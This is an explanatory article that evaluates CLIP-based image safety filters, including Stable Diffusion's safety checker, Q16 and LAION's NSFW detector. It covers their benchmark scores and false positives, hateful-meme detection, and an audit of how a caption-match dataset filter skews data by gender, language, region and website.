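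The safety checker's model card quotes a warning from OpenAI's model card for CLIP that CLIP's performance and biases can depend heavily on which categories a developer includes and excludes. OpenAI's researchers had used CLIP to classify photographs of people into categories that included crime-related ones and non-human animals. They found significant disparities by race and gender, which could change depending on how they constructed the categories. Choosing the checker's phrases is therefore a large part of designing the filter, but almost nobody outside the project could examine that choice when Stable Diffusion was released.

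### Harmless pictures that the checker blocked

When Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the safety checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the pictures were not explicit. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman". The blocked pictures they show all exceeded the threshold for "nsfw", and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" or "18+".

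The researchers concluded that CLIP places pictures of Trump close to "nsfw". All of these matches were with labels and none with a body part, which suggests that the problem came from how people use those words online. With only 15 attempts, the true rate for this prompt could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 79 percent. The difference from the other names is harder to dismiss as chance, though the paper does not give the number of attempts for each.

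In other odd cases, abstract images matched both "nude" and a special-care concept. Boykis got a black image when trying to make a picture of dolphins and could not tell which concept it had matched. The code records the matching concepts internally but returns only the pictures, a yes-or-no flag for each, and a general warning about potential NSFW content.

Reading the code can help to explain such mistakes, but it cannot show how often they happen. The error rate in use depends on the pictures that people generate, and the examples above came from researchers looking for problems and from one writer's bad luck. Leu and colleagues provide a better estimate for harmless pictures. They ran the checker on three collections that they treated as free of NSFW material:

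| Collection | Pictures | Flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures without people | 11,685 | 131 | 1.1% |
| People in COCO | 11,628 | 144 | 1.2% |
| People in captioned web images | 11,106 | 520 | 4.7% |

At these rates, a service that generated a million harmless pictures would black out between 11,000 and 47,000 of them. But Leu and colleagues tested existing images, and the rates may differ for generated ones. They did not measure how many explicit pictures the checker misses, because they lacked a reliable collection of such pictures and had ethical concerns about downloading one.

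Among the web images, the checker flagged 9.1 percent of those showing children under 15, compared with 4.0 percent of those showing adults aged 30 to 64. Many of the flagged images of children showed babies without clothes or in nappies. Leu and colleagues found the higher rate for children hard to explain, but their description of the checker leaves out the special-care concepts. These probably account for part of the difference, because the checker is designed to apply stricter thresholds to images that resemble "young child", which produces some extra false positives.

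The differences by gender were smaller. The checker flagged 5.5 percent of the web images of women and 4.1 percent of those of men, and the two rates were almost the same in COCO. It flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin in both collections.

### Where the checker still runs

The checker has hardly changed since 2022. As of October 2024, the original file of embeddings and thresholds in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-safety-checker* had not changed since the first upload. A proposed update added a copy in a more compact number format. Programmers have made small changes to the code, such as converting the similarities to a standard number format before comparing them. A later copy of the code, in an image demo hosted on Hugging Face, has the same adjustment of 0.01 and the same misspelling of "nsfw" in the comment.

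The checker is also still a default in current software. In July 2025, Hugging Face's Diffusers documentation still listed it as a component of the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, and the setting that requires it was on by default. In September 2026, the library's installation page still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 as its first example. The hosting company fal.ai offers the same generator as an online service, and its August 2026 documentation, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, lists the CompVis checker as the default and a different image classifier as an alternative. Programmers have also ported the checker to other languages. An Elixir version on the package site Hex loads the same sets of concepts and thresholds.

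Later versions of Stable Diffusion have relied less on the safety checker. For version 2.1, Stability AI filtered the training images with LAION's NSFW detector at a cut-off of 0.1, which it called conservative, so that the generator would train on fewer explicit pictures. Rando and colleagues had argued that filtering the training data was likely to be much more effective than any filter on the output.

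Developers who wanted an output filter as well had to add it themselves. One reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* pointed out that the checker does not depend on a particular version of the generator. Another thread, *SDXL Safety Checker*, confirms that the Diffusers pipeline for SDXL, a later model in the series, does not include the checker.

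Researchers disagree about whether the checker is suitable for measuring how many unsafe images a model produces. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering generators away from inappropriate content, considers the checker suitable for warning users but rejects it for measurement because of its "high false positive rate". It uses Q16 and a nudity detector instead. *Hyperbolic Safety Aware Vision Language* (2025) uses the checker alongside those two and two other classifiers. Used alone, the checker would flag almost none of the images from a generator that produced only gore.

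## Tests on images labelled by people

Researchers measure how often a filter errs by running it on pictures that people have labelled and counting the disagreements. Q16's developers reported 96.3 percent accuracy on such a test in 2022. Other researchers have since tested Q16, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and LAION's NSFW detector on pictures from other sources, and got much weaker results.

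### Q16 on its own collection

Schramowski and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation on the 1,674 clearly rated photographs in the Socio-Moral Image Database. They split the photographs into ten parts, learned Q16's two phrase embeddings from nine parts (about 1,500 photographs) and tested them on the tenth (about 167), repeating this until every part had served as the test. The 96.3 percent is the average accuracy with ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP that divides pictures into smaller patches than ViT-B/32 does. With ViT-B/32, accuracy was 94.5 percent. The published code uses the larger ViT-L/14 by default, so anyone who runs it unchanged is not using the version that scored 96.3 percent.

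Cross-validation tests Q16 on photographs held out from training. But all the photographs came from one collection with one pool of raters, and none had a rating near the middle of the scale. The test therefore shows only that CLIP's embeddings separate photographs these raters found clearly bad from those they found clearly good.

On ImageNet, Q16 most often flagged gas masks (797 pictures), guillotines (783) and revolvers (725). It also flagged 554 pictures of ticks and 397 of spiders. Schramowski and colleagues remark that such pictures may be acceptable for training object recognition. Q16 also flagged swastikas, and it found several misogynistic pictures that an earlier survey by hand had missed. The researchers advise against using Q16 to remove specific images.

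### A broader test

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested five conventional filters and three vision-language models on a new collection of images. They defined "unsafe" using the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E. They compiled 158 search phrases from the policy's wording and from examples supplied by a language model. They then collected the images that best matched those phrases from LAION-5B and from Lexica, a public gallery of generated images, most of them made with Stable Diffusion.

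Three of the paper's authors labelled the images. Two of them marked each image as safe, unsafe or "not applicable", a label mainly for pictures too blurred or garbled to judge, and the third voted when they disagreed. The team dropped the 2,786 "not applicable" images, which left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe.

The annotators' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47. Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

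$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. If the three annotators used each label about as often as the final totals suggest, two of them would agree by chance on 37 percent of the images. A kappa of 0.47 then means that two annotators who had read the same definitions agreed on about 66 percent of the images.

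### F1 scores by category

Qu and colleagues scored each filter only on the categories that its documentation and training data appeared to cover. Q16 covers nine categories, but not sexual content. Another filter, MultiHeaded, consists of five linear probes that its developers trained on the CLIP embeddings of 800 generated images. The table gives both filters' F1 scores and that of an imaginary program that flags every picture. If a share p of the pictures is unsafe, that program has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p).

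| Category | Share unsafe | Flagging everything | Q16 | MultiHeaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16% | 0.28 | 0.533 | 0.292 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.37 | 0.475 | – |
| Violence | 42% | 0.59 | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.31 | 0.483 | – |
| Sexual | 65% | 0.79 | – | 0.757 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.68 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| Illegal activity | 52% | 0.69 | 0.571 | – |
| Deception | 35% | 0.52 | 0.652 | – |
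| Political | 59% | 0.74 | 0.482 | 0.600 |
| Health | 36% | 0.53 | 0.498 | – |

None of the conventional filters covers the eleventh category, spam.

Q16's scores range from 0.475 for harassment to 0.784 for shocking images, all far below the 0.97 it reached on its own collection. In three categories (illegal activity, political content and health), it scores lower than the program that flags everything. The definitions account for part of this. OpenAI's policy counted ballot boxes, protests and vaccination as content to keep out, but few people asked to rate photographs from morally bad to morally good would put a ballot box at the bad end. Hate is a more useful category for judging Q16, which scores well above the flag-everything figure there and also above GPT-4V (0.423), the OpenAI vision-language model that did best overall, though some swastika tattoos and antisemitic caricatures got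 past both.

For sexual images, the comparison includes four conventional filters. One of them, NudeNet, is a nudity detector that does not use CLIP.

| Filter | All sexual-category images | From LAION-5B | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LAION's detector | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.624 | 0.650 | 0.596 |
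| Flagging everything | 0.786 | 0.817 | 0.757 |

Stable Diffusion's checker has the highest F1 score of the four, but flagging every picture would score the same. F1 doesn't count harmless pictures that are correctly cleared, and when two thirds of the pictures are unsafe, flagging all of them still gives a precision of two thirds. A filter that caught 70 percent of the unsafe pictures with 90 percent precision would also score 0.79, while wrongly flagging only 14 percent of the harmless ones. The checker's F1 score is consistent with either behavior, but it is probably closer to the selective filter, given the false positive rates of 1 to 5 percent that Leu and colleagues measured on harmless images.

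The same problem affects later work that uses this benchmark. *KidsNanny* (2026), which describes a moderation system for children, reports an F1 score of 0.767 for ShieldGemma 2, a Google moderation model, on the 1,054 images in the sexual category. ShieldGemma 2's developers had reported 0.642. *KidsNanny* suggests that the threshold, the model's instructions or the choice of test images could explain the gap. Flagging every image would give a higher F1 score than either of these.

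Researchers often combine Q16 with NudeNet to cover more kinds of content, treating an image as unsafe if either filter flags it. Qu and colleagues calculated an F1 score of 0.665 for this combination over the ten categories that the two filters cover between them. Flagging every image would score 0.57, so the combination is only a modest improvement for a pair of filters that so many papers have used to measure the safety of image generators.

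### False alarms on pictures of women

LAION's detector wrongly flags some kinds of harmless picture far more often than others. Leu and colleagues ran it with a cut-off of 0.7 on the three collections they used for Stable Diffusion's checker. It flagged one of the 11,685 pictures without people, but 7.5 percent of the captioned web images of people.

People had labelled the apparent gender of everyone shown in those web images. The detector's false positive rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. Given the numbers of women and men in the collection, it must have flagged about 19 percent of the pictures of women and 1 percent of the pictures of men. Most of the flagged pictures of women showed everyday activities such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Many of the flagged pictures of men showed features that people associate with women.

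This result is more informative than the detector's overall accuracy of 96.1 percent in LAION's own test. If a dataset builder's web images resembled these, deleting everything above this cut-off would remove about a fifth of the harmless pictures of women but few of the harmless pictures of landscapes.

### Why scores fall on generated images

The F1 score of Stable Diffusion's checker falls from 0.833 on the LAION-5B images to 0.727 on the generated ones, although it was built to inspect generated images. The score of LAION's detector falls by about as much. Qu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to a mismatch between a filter's training images and the test images. LAION's detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images, while MultiHeaded was trained only on generated ones and does better on them. Stable Diffusion's checker had no training of its own, but it depends on what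 CLIP learned from web images in or before 2021.

When the researchers sorted the mistakes into groups of similar images, they found that many of the generated pictures the filters missed had an artistic style or an unusual layout. A follow-up test supported style and layout as an explanation for the misses, but it used only 17 photographs. The filters had classified all of them correctly to begin with, so the filters' scores could only stay the same or fall.

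The share of unsafe images, which affects F1, also differs between the two sources. In the sexual category, 69 percent of the LAION-5B images are unsafe, compared with 61 percent of the generated ones. A filter that caught 80 percent of unsafe images and wrongly flagged 30 percent of harmless ones in both sources would have an F1 of 0.83 on the LAION-5B images and 0.80 on the generated ones. This difference in the share of unsafe images therefore probably explains only a small part of the drop in the checker's F1.

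The mix of safe and unsafe images matters much more for Q16. Its score for hate falls from 0.641 on LAION-5B images to 0.336 on generated ones, but the share of hateful images also falls, from 22 to 10 percent. Its score for health-related images rises from 0.144 to 0.615 as the unsafe share rises from 21 to 53 percent. Q16's score moves in the same direction as the unsafe share in eight of its nine categories. The exception is violence, where the score falls from 0.693 to 0.612 even though the unsafe share is higher among the generated images. Violence is therefore the clearest evidence that Q16 has more trouble with generated images.

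### Training on one collection and testing on another

Qu and colleagues also trained new CLIP-based filters on 80 percent of their images and tested them on the other 20 percent. One method used a small neural network on top of CLIP's picture embeddings for each category, much like LAION's detector. The other learned a pair of phrases for each category, as Q16 does. They then tried both on images from five other sources:

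| Test images | Small networks | Learned phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of UnsafeBench | 0.859 | 0.687 |
| Average of five other collections | 0.752 | 0.802 |
| Socio-Moral Image Database (one of the five) | 0.365 | 0.623 |

The small networks do much better than the learned phrases on images like those used for training, but the learned phrases have the higher average on the other collections. This may be because the networks have more adjustable weights and so can learn more of the peculiarities of one collection, but one experiment is not enough to establish this.

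Both methods did poorly on the photographs used to build Q16, as did GPT-4V, which had an F1 score of 0.532. Q16's developers had reported 0.97 on the same kind of photographs. Much of this gap is probably because the labels mean different things, since one group of raters can judge a picture morally bad even if it doesn't break OpenAI's policy.

### Comparisons with people in 2026

Some recent studies have checked filters against people's judgements of newer generated images. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed a filter to compare the safety of several image generators. To choose one, they had two people label a random sample of 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. The two agreed well (a kappa of 0.786 on a version of the measure for two raters) and settled their differences by discussion. Three filters then agreed with the final labels at these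 rates:

| Filter | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 59.0% |
| MultiHeaded | 73.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 89.2% |

With 400 images, chance could shift each figure by three to five points, so the ranking is reliable. Stable Diffusion's checker scored low partly because it tests only for sexual content, while Leng and colleagues also counted violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures as unsafe. MultiHeaded has a probe for each of these five categories. Agreement also depends on the share of unsafe pictures in the sample. If 41 percent had been unsafe, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 59 percent of the time.

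The choice of filter affected one of the study's comparisons. On a set of long, detailed prompts, OpenAI's service rated all five generators based on language models less safe than the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The researchers repeated the analysis with MultiHeaded, which gave one of the five generators, Janus, a lower average unsafe score (0.313) than either version of Stable Diffusion (0.383 and 0.337). Leng and colleagues describe the overall trend as consistent, which is fair for most of the generators but not for Janus on these prompts.

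*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) presents a method for making image generators safer and compares Q16 with people on a larger scale. Five doctoral students labelled 1,000 images from each of four set-ups without knowing which set-up had produced them. The set-ups formed two pairs, and each set-up added either an existing method or the new one to a safeguard.

| Safeguard and added method | Unsafe according to people | Unsafe according to Q16 |
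|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, existing method | 44.1% | 31.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, new method | 15.3% | 18.1% |
| SAFREE, existing method | 47.9% | 43.7% |
| SAFREE, new method | 13.1% | 17.4% |

The new method has the lower unsafe share in both pairs, whether people or Q16 label the images, but the improvement is smaller with Q16's labels. In the first pair, the reduction is 65 percent according to people and 42 percent according to Q16. The unsafe shares are totals, so even where they nearly match, Q16 and the students may have flagged different images.

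The images came from prompts in the MMA-Diffusion benchmark. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats it as a nudity benchmark, and uses Q16 only for other kinds of content because Q16's phrases were not trained specifically for nudity. But using Q16 on nudity cannot fully explain the results in *Decoupled Safety Control*, because NudeNet gave almost the same percentages there. By November 2026, the paper on spatial guidance called both filters "legacy detectors". It still reported their results, alongside those of a vision-language model and a comparison with human judgements.

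### Hateful memes

Memes are a harder test for CLIP because their hateful meaning often comes from the combination of a picture and its words. A harmless photograph and a harmless sentence can together insult a group of people, and a filter that judges each separately will miss the insult.

Simple ways of combining CLIP's embeddings have the same weakness. Suppose a classifier averages the picture embedding x and the text embedding y, then applies a set of learned weights w:

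$$w\cdot\frac{x+y}{2}=\frac{w\cdot x}{2}+\frac{w\cdot y}{2}$$

The result is a score for the picture plus a score for the text. Two pictures and two sentences can make four memes. If picture 1 is hateful with sentence 1 and picture 2 is hateful with sentence 2, but the other two combinations are harmless, then the hateful pair and the harmless pair have the same total score, because each pair uses both pictures and both sentences once. No choice of weights can therefore give both hateful memes a higher score than both harmless ones.

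*GatedCLIP* (2026) tested an averaging classifier on Hateful Memes, a dataset Facebook released for a competition. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful meme scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Averaging reached 0.49, no better than guessing, while a more elaborate trained combination of the same embeddings reached 0.66.

CLIP does much better when it is adapted more thoroughly to the task. *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.80 on Hateful Memes for CLIP after additional training on labelled memes. The best CLIP-based system in its comparison, RGCL, reached 0.87. RGCL's training moves the embeddings of memes with the same label closer together and those of similar-looking memes with different labels further apart. The near-random result in *GatedCLIP*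 is therefore evidence against simple averaging rather than against CLIP as a starting point.

Mei and colleagues then tested RGCL on memes from collections it had not been trained on. For the test on Hateful Memes, they trained it on HarMeme, a collection of political memes about COVID-19, and for the other five tests, they trained it on Hateful Memes.

| Test collection | Accuracy, trained on the same collection | Accuracy, trained on a different one |
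|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 78.8% | 66.9% |
| HarMeme | 87.0% | 61.1% |
| MAMI | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| Harm-P | 89.9% | 56.4% |
| MultiOFF | 67.1% | 53.7% |
| PrideMM | 76.3% | 59.8% |

Accuracy falls by 12 to 34 points. The collections differ in subject and in what their makers counted as harmful, so some of the loss comes from differences in labelling. A platform would face both problems, because the subjects of memes change with the news and the platform's rules will not match those of any research collection.

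Filters given only an image may still pick up some of the words in it. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) found that CLIP did much better with a meme's image alone than with its text alone. According to the paper, this is likely because the image includes the words and CLIP has some ability to read them.

### When hateful images are rare

In UnsafeBench's hate category, Q16 flagged 69.4 percent of the hateful images and 16.6 percent of the others. About 16 percent of the images in that category are hateful, so nearly half of Q16's flags would be correct.

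On a platform, hateful images would probably make up a much smaller share. If 1 percent of a million uploads were hateful, the same error rates would give these results:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,940 | 164,340 | 171,280 |
| Not flagged | 3,060 | 825,660 | 828,720 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the flagged images would be hateful. A moderator who spent ten seconds on each would need 476 hours to get through them, and more than 3,000 hateful images would never reach the moderator at all. In general, with a share p of hateful images, recall r and false positive rate f,

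$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

Q16's false positive rate would have to fall from 16.6 percent to 0.7 percent, with no loss of recall, for half of its flags to be correct when 1 percent of images are hateful (p = 0.01). GPT-4V missed fewer hateful images in the same test (14.4 percent) but wrongly flagged 42.5 percent of the harmless ones, so only 2 percent of its flags would be correct at the same prevalence.

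The calculation may underestimate the share of Q16's flags that would be correct. The harmless images in this category came from searches for hate-related phrases, so they probably look more suspicious than ordinary holiday photographs. Q16 flagged only about 3 percent of ImageNet, using phrases learned from more extreme examples. If it wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless uploads and still caught 69.4 percent of the hateful ones, only 19 percent of its flags would be correct.

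These figures also apply only when nobody is trying to get past the filter, since Qu and colleagues found that deliberately altered images get past it more often.

### Disputed labels and keyword searches

Benchmark labels are treated as correct, but people disagree about many of the pictures. In UnsafeBench, some of the mistakes counted against a filter are on pictures that divided the annotators. A third vote settled the label, but those pictures are still ambiguous. All three annotators were researchers on the project. Qu and colleagues chose this arrangement because recognising hate symbols takes expertise and they wanted to expose fewer people to the images, but it means the labels reflect only three people's reading of one company's policy.

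More careful labelling would not resolve some disputes, such as how to treat nudity in art. Qu and colleagues call it an open question whether unsafe content remains unsafe in an artistic form. They decided that it does for their benchmark, so a painted nude that a filter lets through counts as an error. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, regard blocking artistic nudity as censorship, so blocking the same painting would lower a filter's score in their study but improve it in Qu and colleagues'. They tested three NSFW classifiers on artistic nudes and found biases related to gender and artistic style.

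Researchers who collect test images by keyword search get pictures that match the phrases they thought of, and UnsafeBench's 158 phrases cannot represent everything that people upload or generate. LAION's search tool finds pictures by their CLIP embeddings. If CLIP fails to connect a hate symbol with words about hate, a search for those words is unlikely to return it, and a CLIP-based filter is likely to miss it too. The benchmark would then contain too few of the pictures that such filters find hardest, and the filters' measured recall would be too high.

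Keyword searches also determine a benchmark's share of unsafe pictures, which affects precision and F1 scores. False positive and false negative rates are more likely to hold on other datasets and platforms, but only if the pictures are similar. UnsafeBench contains no CSAM, which is illegal to possess, so its scores don't measure how often these filters would miss it.

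## Counts of what dataset filters keep, by group, region and website

Billions of web images are too many to label by hand, so researchers studying a dataset filter sort the images into groups automatically and compare their pass rates, the share of each group that the filter keeps. Hong and colleagues knew of no earlier audit of this kind for image-text data. They applied DataComp's caption-match filter, which keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest ViT-L/14 scores, to the small version of CommonPool. It kept 3.84 million of the 12.8 million pairs. Because the overall pass rate was fixed in advance, only the differences between groups are informative.

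### How the auditors guessed who was in the data

CommonPool has no information about the people in its images, so Hong and colleagues had to guess demographic groups from the captions and images. They searched the captions for identity keywords such as "woman", "Muslim" or "gay", using a list from an earlier audit of a text dataset. They also sent 100,000 images to Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, which found faces in about 18,000. They studied the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one face, so that each had a single guessed gender and age.

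Face-analysis services make more mistakes on some groups than on others, so the team added a method based on CLIP. They cropped each CommonPool picture to the face and compared its CLIP embedding with those of photographs in the Chicago Face Database, which shows 597 people who stated their own gender and race. To guess race, they assigned each face the most common label among its five nearest photographs. To guess gender, they used the seven nearest and counted only faces for which all seven had the same label.

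On 160 photographs held back from the database, this method labeled gender correctly every time and race correctly 90.6 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of the time for Latina women. The database consists of posed portraits, so accuracy on ordinary web pictures may well be lower. Hong and colleagues treat the resulting labels as a record of how CLIP groups faces, not as facts about the people.

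### Captions that mention a group

Pass rates for the identity keywords ranged from about 30 to about 70 percent, according to the descriptions of the charts in Hong and colleagues. Captions containing "woman" or "women" passed 61 percent of the time. Those containing "gay", "lesbian", "transgender" or "homosexual" had pass rates near the bottom of the range.

The filter keeps a noticeably smaller share of captions with LGBTQ+ words than of English captions as a whole (0.3 versus 0.48). The filter's overall pass rate is also 0.3, but English captions are the better comparison because the keywords are all English.

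The earlier audit of a text dataset had found a similar pattern, but that filter used a blocklist, removing any text that contained a forbidden word, whereas a caption-match filter has no such list. One possible reason for the low rates is that a photograph rarely shows a person's sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it describes something CLIP cannot detect in the picture. This would fit the result for "Christian", which was also among the keywords with the lowest pass rates, though Hong and colleagues do not emphasise it. Forms of "Latino" were among them too, but the explanation fits those less well.

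A caption can contain a group keyword without referring to that group. The auditors set aside "black" and "white" after finding that captions with these words mostly described clothes. Other keywords may have the same problem, since "straight" can describe jeans and "Christian" is a first name and part of several brand names. Some keywords, including "lesbian", "bisexual" and "nonbinary", were also very rare in the sample, which makes their pass rates less certain.

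Pass rates changed again when a caption mentioned both an ethnic or regional group and a gender:

| Keyword | With a word for women | With a word for men |
|---|---|---|
| Latino, Latina or Latinx | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Asian | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| European | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Hong and colleagues link the higher rates for Latina and Asian women to American media's long history of sexualising both groups. The table is consistent with that explanation but isn't enough to test it. Some combinations are also too rare to interpret. Captions mentioning both "Asian" and "Christian" passed at a rate of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for "European" and "Christian", but the auditors needed only ten captions to report a combination. If the 0.17 came from 2 captions out of 12, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45.

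The team also looked for ordinary words that pass more often in captions about one gender than the other. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often in captions about women, and "technology", "career" and "person" in captions about men. The pass rates differed by 0.1 to 0.2. Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. A word that appears in 50 captions about women and 50 about men will often show a random gap of 0.1, and the auditors picked the 20 largest gaps in each direction. The words that passed more often in captions about men also included "Texas" and "comfortable", which fit no obvious stereotype.

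### How a small gap in pass rates widens a large one

Rekognition labelled more of the single-face images male than female, and the male-imputed images also passed more often, by 3.8 percentage points. Hong and colleagues call this combination exclusion amplification: a group that is already under-represented loses a larger share of its images to the filter. If M and F are the numbers of male-imputed and female-imputed images before filtering, and p_M and p_F are their pass rates, then the ratio after filtering is

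$$\frac{M'}{F'}=\frac{M}{F}\times\frac{p_M}{p_F}$$

The audit reports 42.1 percent more male-imputed than female-imputed images before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards. Together with the gap of 3.8 points, these figures imply pass rates of about 0.286 and 0.248. For 11,000 images, the numbers work out as follows:

| | Male-imputed | Female-imputed | Male images per 100 female |
|---|---|---|---|
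| Before filtering | 6,456 | 4,544 | 142 |
| Pass rate | 28.6% | 24.8% | |
| After filtering | 1,845 | 1,126 | 164 |

The filter keeps 28.6 percent of male-imputed images and 24.8 percent of female-imputed images. This 3.8-point gap raises the ratio of male to female images by 15 percent. The same change lowers the female-imputed share of all the images from 41 to 38 percent.

The nearest-neighbour method gave a similar result on fewer images. The filter kept 847 of 3,070 male-imputed images and 608 of 2,444 female-imputed ones, which increased the male surplus from 26 to 39 percent. The gap in pass rates was 2.7 points, though with this many images the true gap could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 5 points. The Rekognition result, based on twice as many images, is much less likely to be due to chance. The two methods agreed on 95.4 percent of the faces both labelled.

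Female-imputed faces passed only about a quarter of the time, while captions mentioning a woman or women passed 61 percent of the time. The figures differ because they cover different sets of image-text pairs. A caption that mentions a woman is at least an attempt to describe the picture, but many pictures of women probably have a product name or a headline as their alt text. Counting by caption and counting by face can therefore give very different impressions of how a filter treats the same group. Hong and colleagues analysed the captions and the pictures separately and left combining the two to later work.

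The gap between the genders varied with age:

| Age guessed by Rekognition | Female-imputed images | Pass rate | Male-imputed images | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 203 | 0.28 | 105 | 0.23 |
| 10–19 | 624 | 0.24 | 379 | 0.23 |
| 40–49 | 348 | 0.20 | 799 | 0.28 |
| 50–59 | 243 | 0.24 | 737 | 0.28 |
| 60–69 | 54 | 0.22 | 290 | 0.28 |

Between the ages of 40 and 69, men outnumbered women by 2.8 to 1 before filtering and by about 3.7 to 1 afterwards, the clearest case of exclusion amplification in the face data. The audit's summary also lists younger men among the groups that the filter excludes more often, but the evidence for that is weak. Under the age of 20, the pass rate for male-imputed images was about 2 percentage points lower than for female-imputed ones, and with so few images a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

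### Race does not follow the same pattern

Black-imputed images had the highest pass rate, followed by Latino-imputed, White-imputed and Asian-imputed ones, so filters don't always amplify existing imbalances. Among Black-imputed faces, the rate was 0.35 for men and 0.29 for women. White-imputed images were still the majority after filtering because they had started as 66.8 percent of the faces that the team labelled by race.

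The auditors therefore found exclusion amplification for gender, older age and language, but not for every minority. The race labels are also the least reliable in the audit. They come from CLIP, the model whose filtering the auditors were studying. For instance, if CLIP places some dark or poorly lit photographs of White people near Black faces in the database, the audit counts those photographs as Black-imputed.

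### Language and region

Language made a much larger difference than gender. Hong and colleagues ran language-detection software on 100,000 captions and found that 35.5 percent were in English. The filter kept 48 percent of the English captions, but no more than about 35 percent of those in any other common language. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese came next. Among non-English languages, the filter generally removed a larger share of captions in the rarer ones.

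The figures imply that the filter raises the English share of captions from 35.5 percent of the pool to about 57 percent of what it keeps. English captions that pass make up 0.355 × 0.48, or 17 percent, of the whole pool, and the filter keeps 30 percent in total. Captions in all other languages together pass about 20 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for English.

This result is expected because CLIP's developers trained it on English text. A Thai caption may describe its picture perfectly and still get a low score because the text encoder was trained on little Thai. Hong and colleagues think the result also casts doubt on whether the non-English part of LAION-5B is a fair sample of the world's languages. The doubt is reasonable, but their numbers do not apply to that part of the dataset because LAION filtered its captions with a multilingual version of CLIP.

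The audit estimated a website's region from the ending of its web address, such as a country code, and from the location of the computer that hosts it. The address endings with the highest pass rates belonged mainly to Western countries, and those with the lowest mainly to non-Western ones. The team looked up the host location for a random million pairs and found it for about 770,000, more than half of which were in the United States. Western countries again tended to have higher pass rates, but among countries with at least 5,000 pairs, India had the highest rate, at 0.43, and Japan had the lowest, at 0.10.

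India's position suggests that language explains much of the regional difference, since many Indian websites are in English and few Japanese ones are. The auditors also found that the difference between Western and non-Western countries shrank, and sometimes disappeared, when they repeated the analysis with English captions only. Host locations are rough evidence of a website's origin, because a company in one country often rents servers in another.

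A developer could avoid the shift towards English by setting a separate cut-off for each language. If the filter kept the top 30 percent of captions in every language, the English share would stay at 35.5 percent. The developer would also need a multilingual model, because an English-trained CLIP cannot rank Thai captions reliably. Many dataset builders instead drop all non-English captions, but *No Filter* (2024) found that models trained on English captions alone lose the most accuracy on photographs from poorer and non-Western households.

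### Which websites do best

Pass rates varied even more by type of website. Hong and colleagues used a Cloudflare service to categorize about 94,000 websites, which accounted for roughly 400,000 image-text pairs. Stock-photo sites had a pass rate of 0.65, about 20 points above the next category, photography. Social networks had the lowest rate, at 0.15. The individual websites with the highest rates, from 0.60 to 0.85, included Shutterstock, 123RF and several other picture agencies.

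Stock-photo agencies have a strong reason to write accurate captions, because their customers search for pictures by description, while people who post holiday photos on social networks usually have no such reason. In favoring stock photos, the filter works as its designers intended. But the filtered dataset contains a much larger share of posed commercial photography than the web does, so the way agencies choose and caption the people in their pictures has more influence on what a model trained on it learns about people.

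The auditors were also concerned about copyright. The filter favours pictures that their owners sell, and some of the agency pictures were small previews without watermarks. Another top site was Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell worksheets to one another, and the pictures there are often the worksheets themselves.

In a list of popular news sites, American and British sites had much higher pass rates than those from other countries, and *The New York Times* was well above average. But Cloudflare's broader news and media category had a slightly below-average pass rate. Hong and colleagues suggest that this category includes many smaller outlets.

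### Alt text or CLIP?

A difference in pass rates shows that the filter changes the mix of groups in a dataset. As Hong and colleagues say, it does not show that a picture would have passed if it had shown a different person. Pictures of one group may come more often from websites with careful alt text, and then even an unbiased measure of image-text match would keep more of them. Hong and colleagues could not check this across CommonPool, but they argue that the disparities matter anyway because a model trained on the filtered data will see fewer examples from the excluded groups.

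*Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023) reports CLIP scores for equally well-labelled photographs of household objects from homes with different incomes, which rules out badly written alt text as the cause of differences in score. The scores rose with income (a rank correlation of 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) and were highest for upper-middle incomes. About 75 percent of the images from the lowest income bracket scored below 0.25. The quarter of images from the poorest homes had the lowest average score with all three versions of CLIP tested, so a larger model did not remove the gap.

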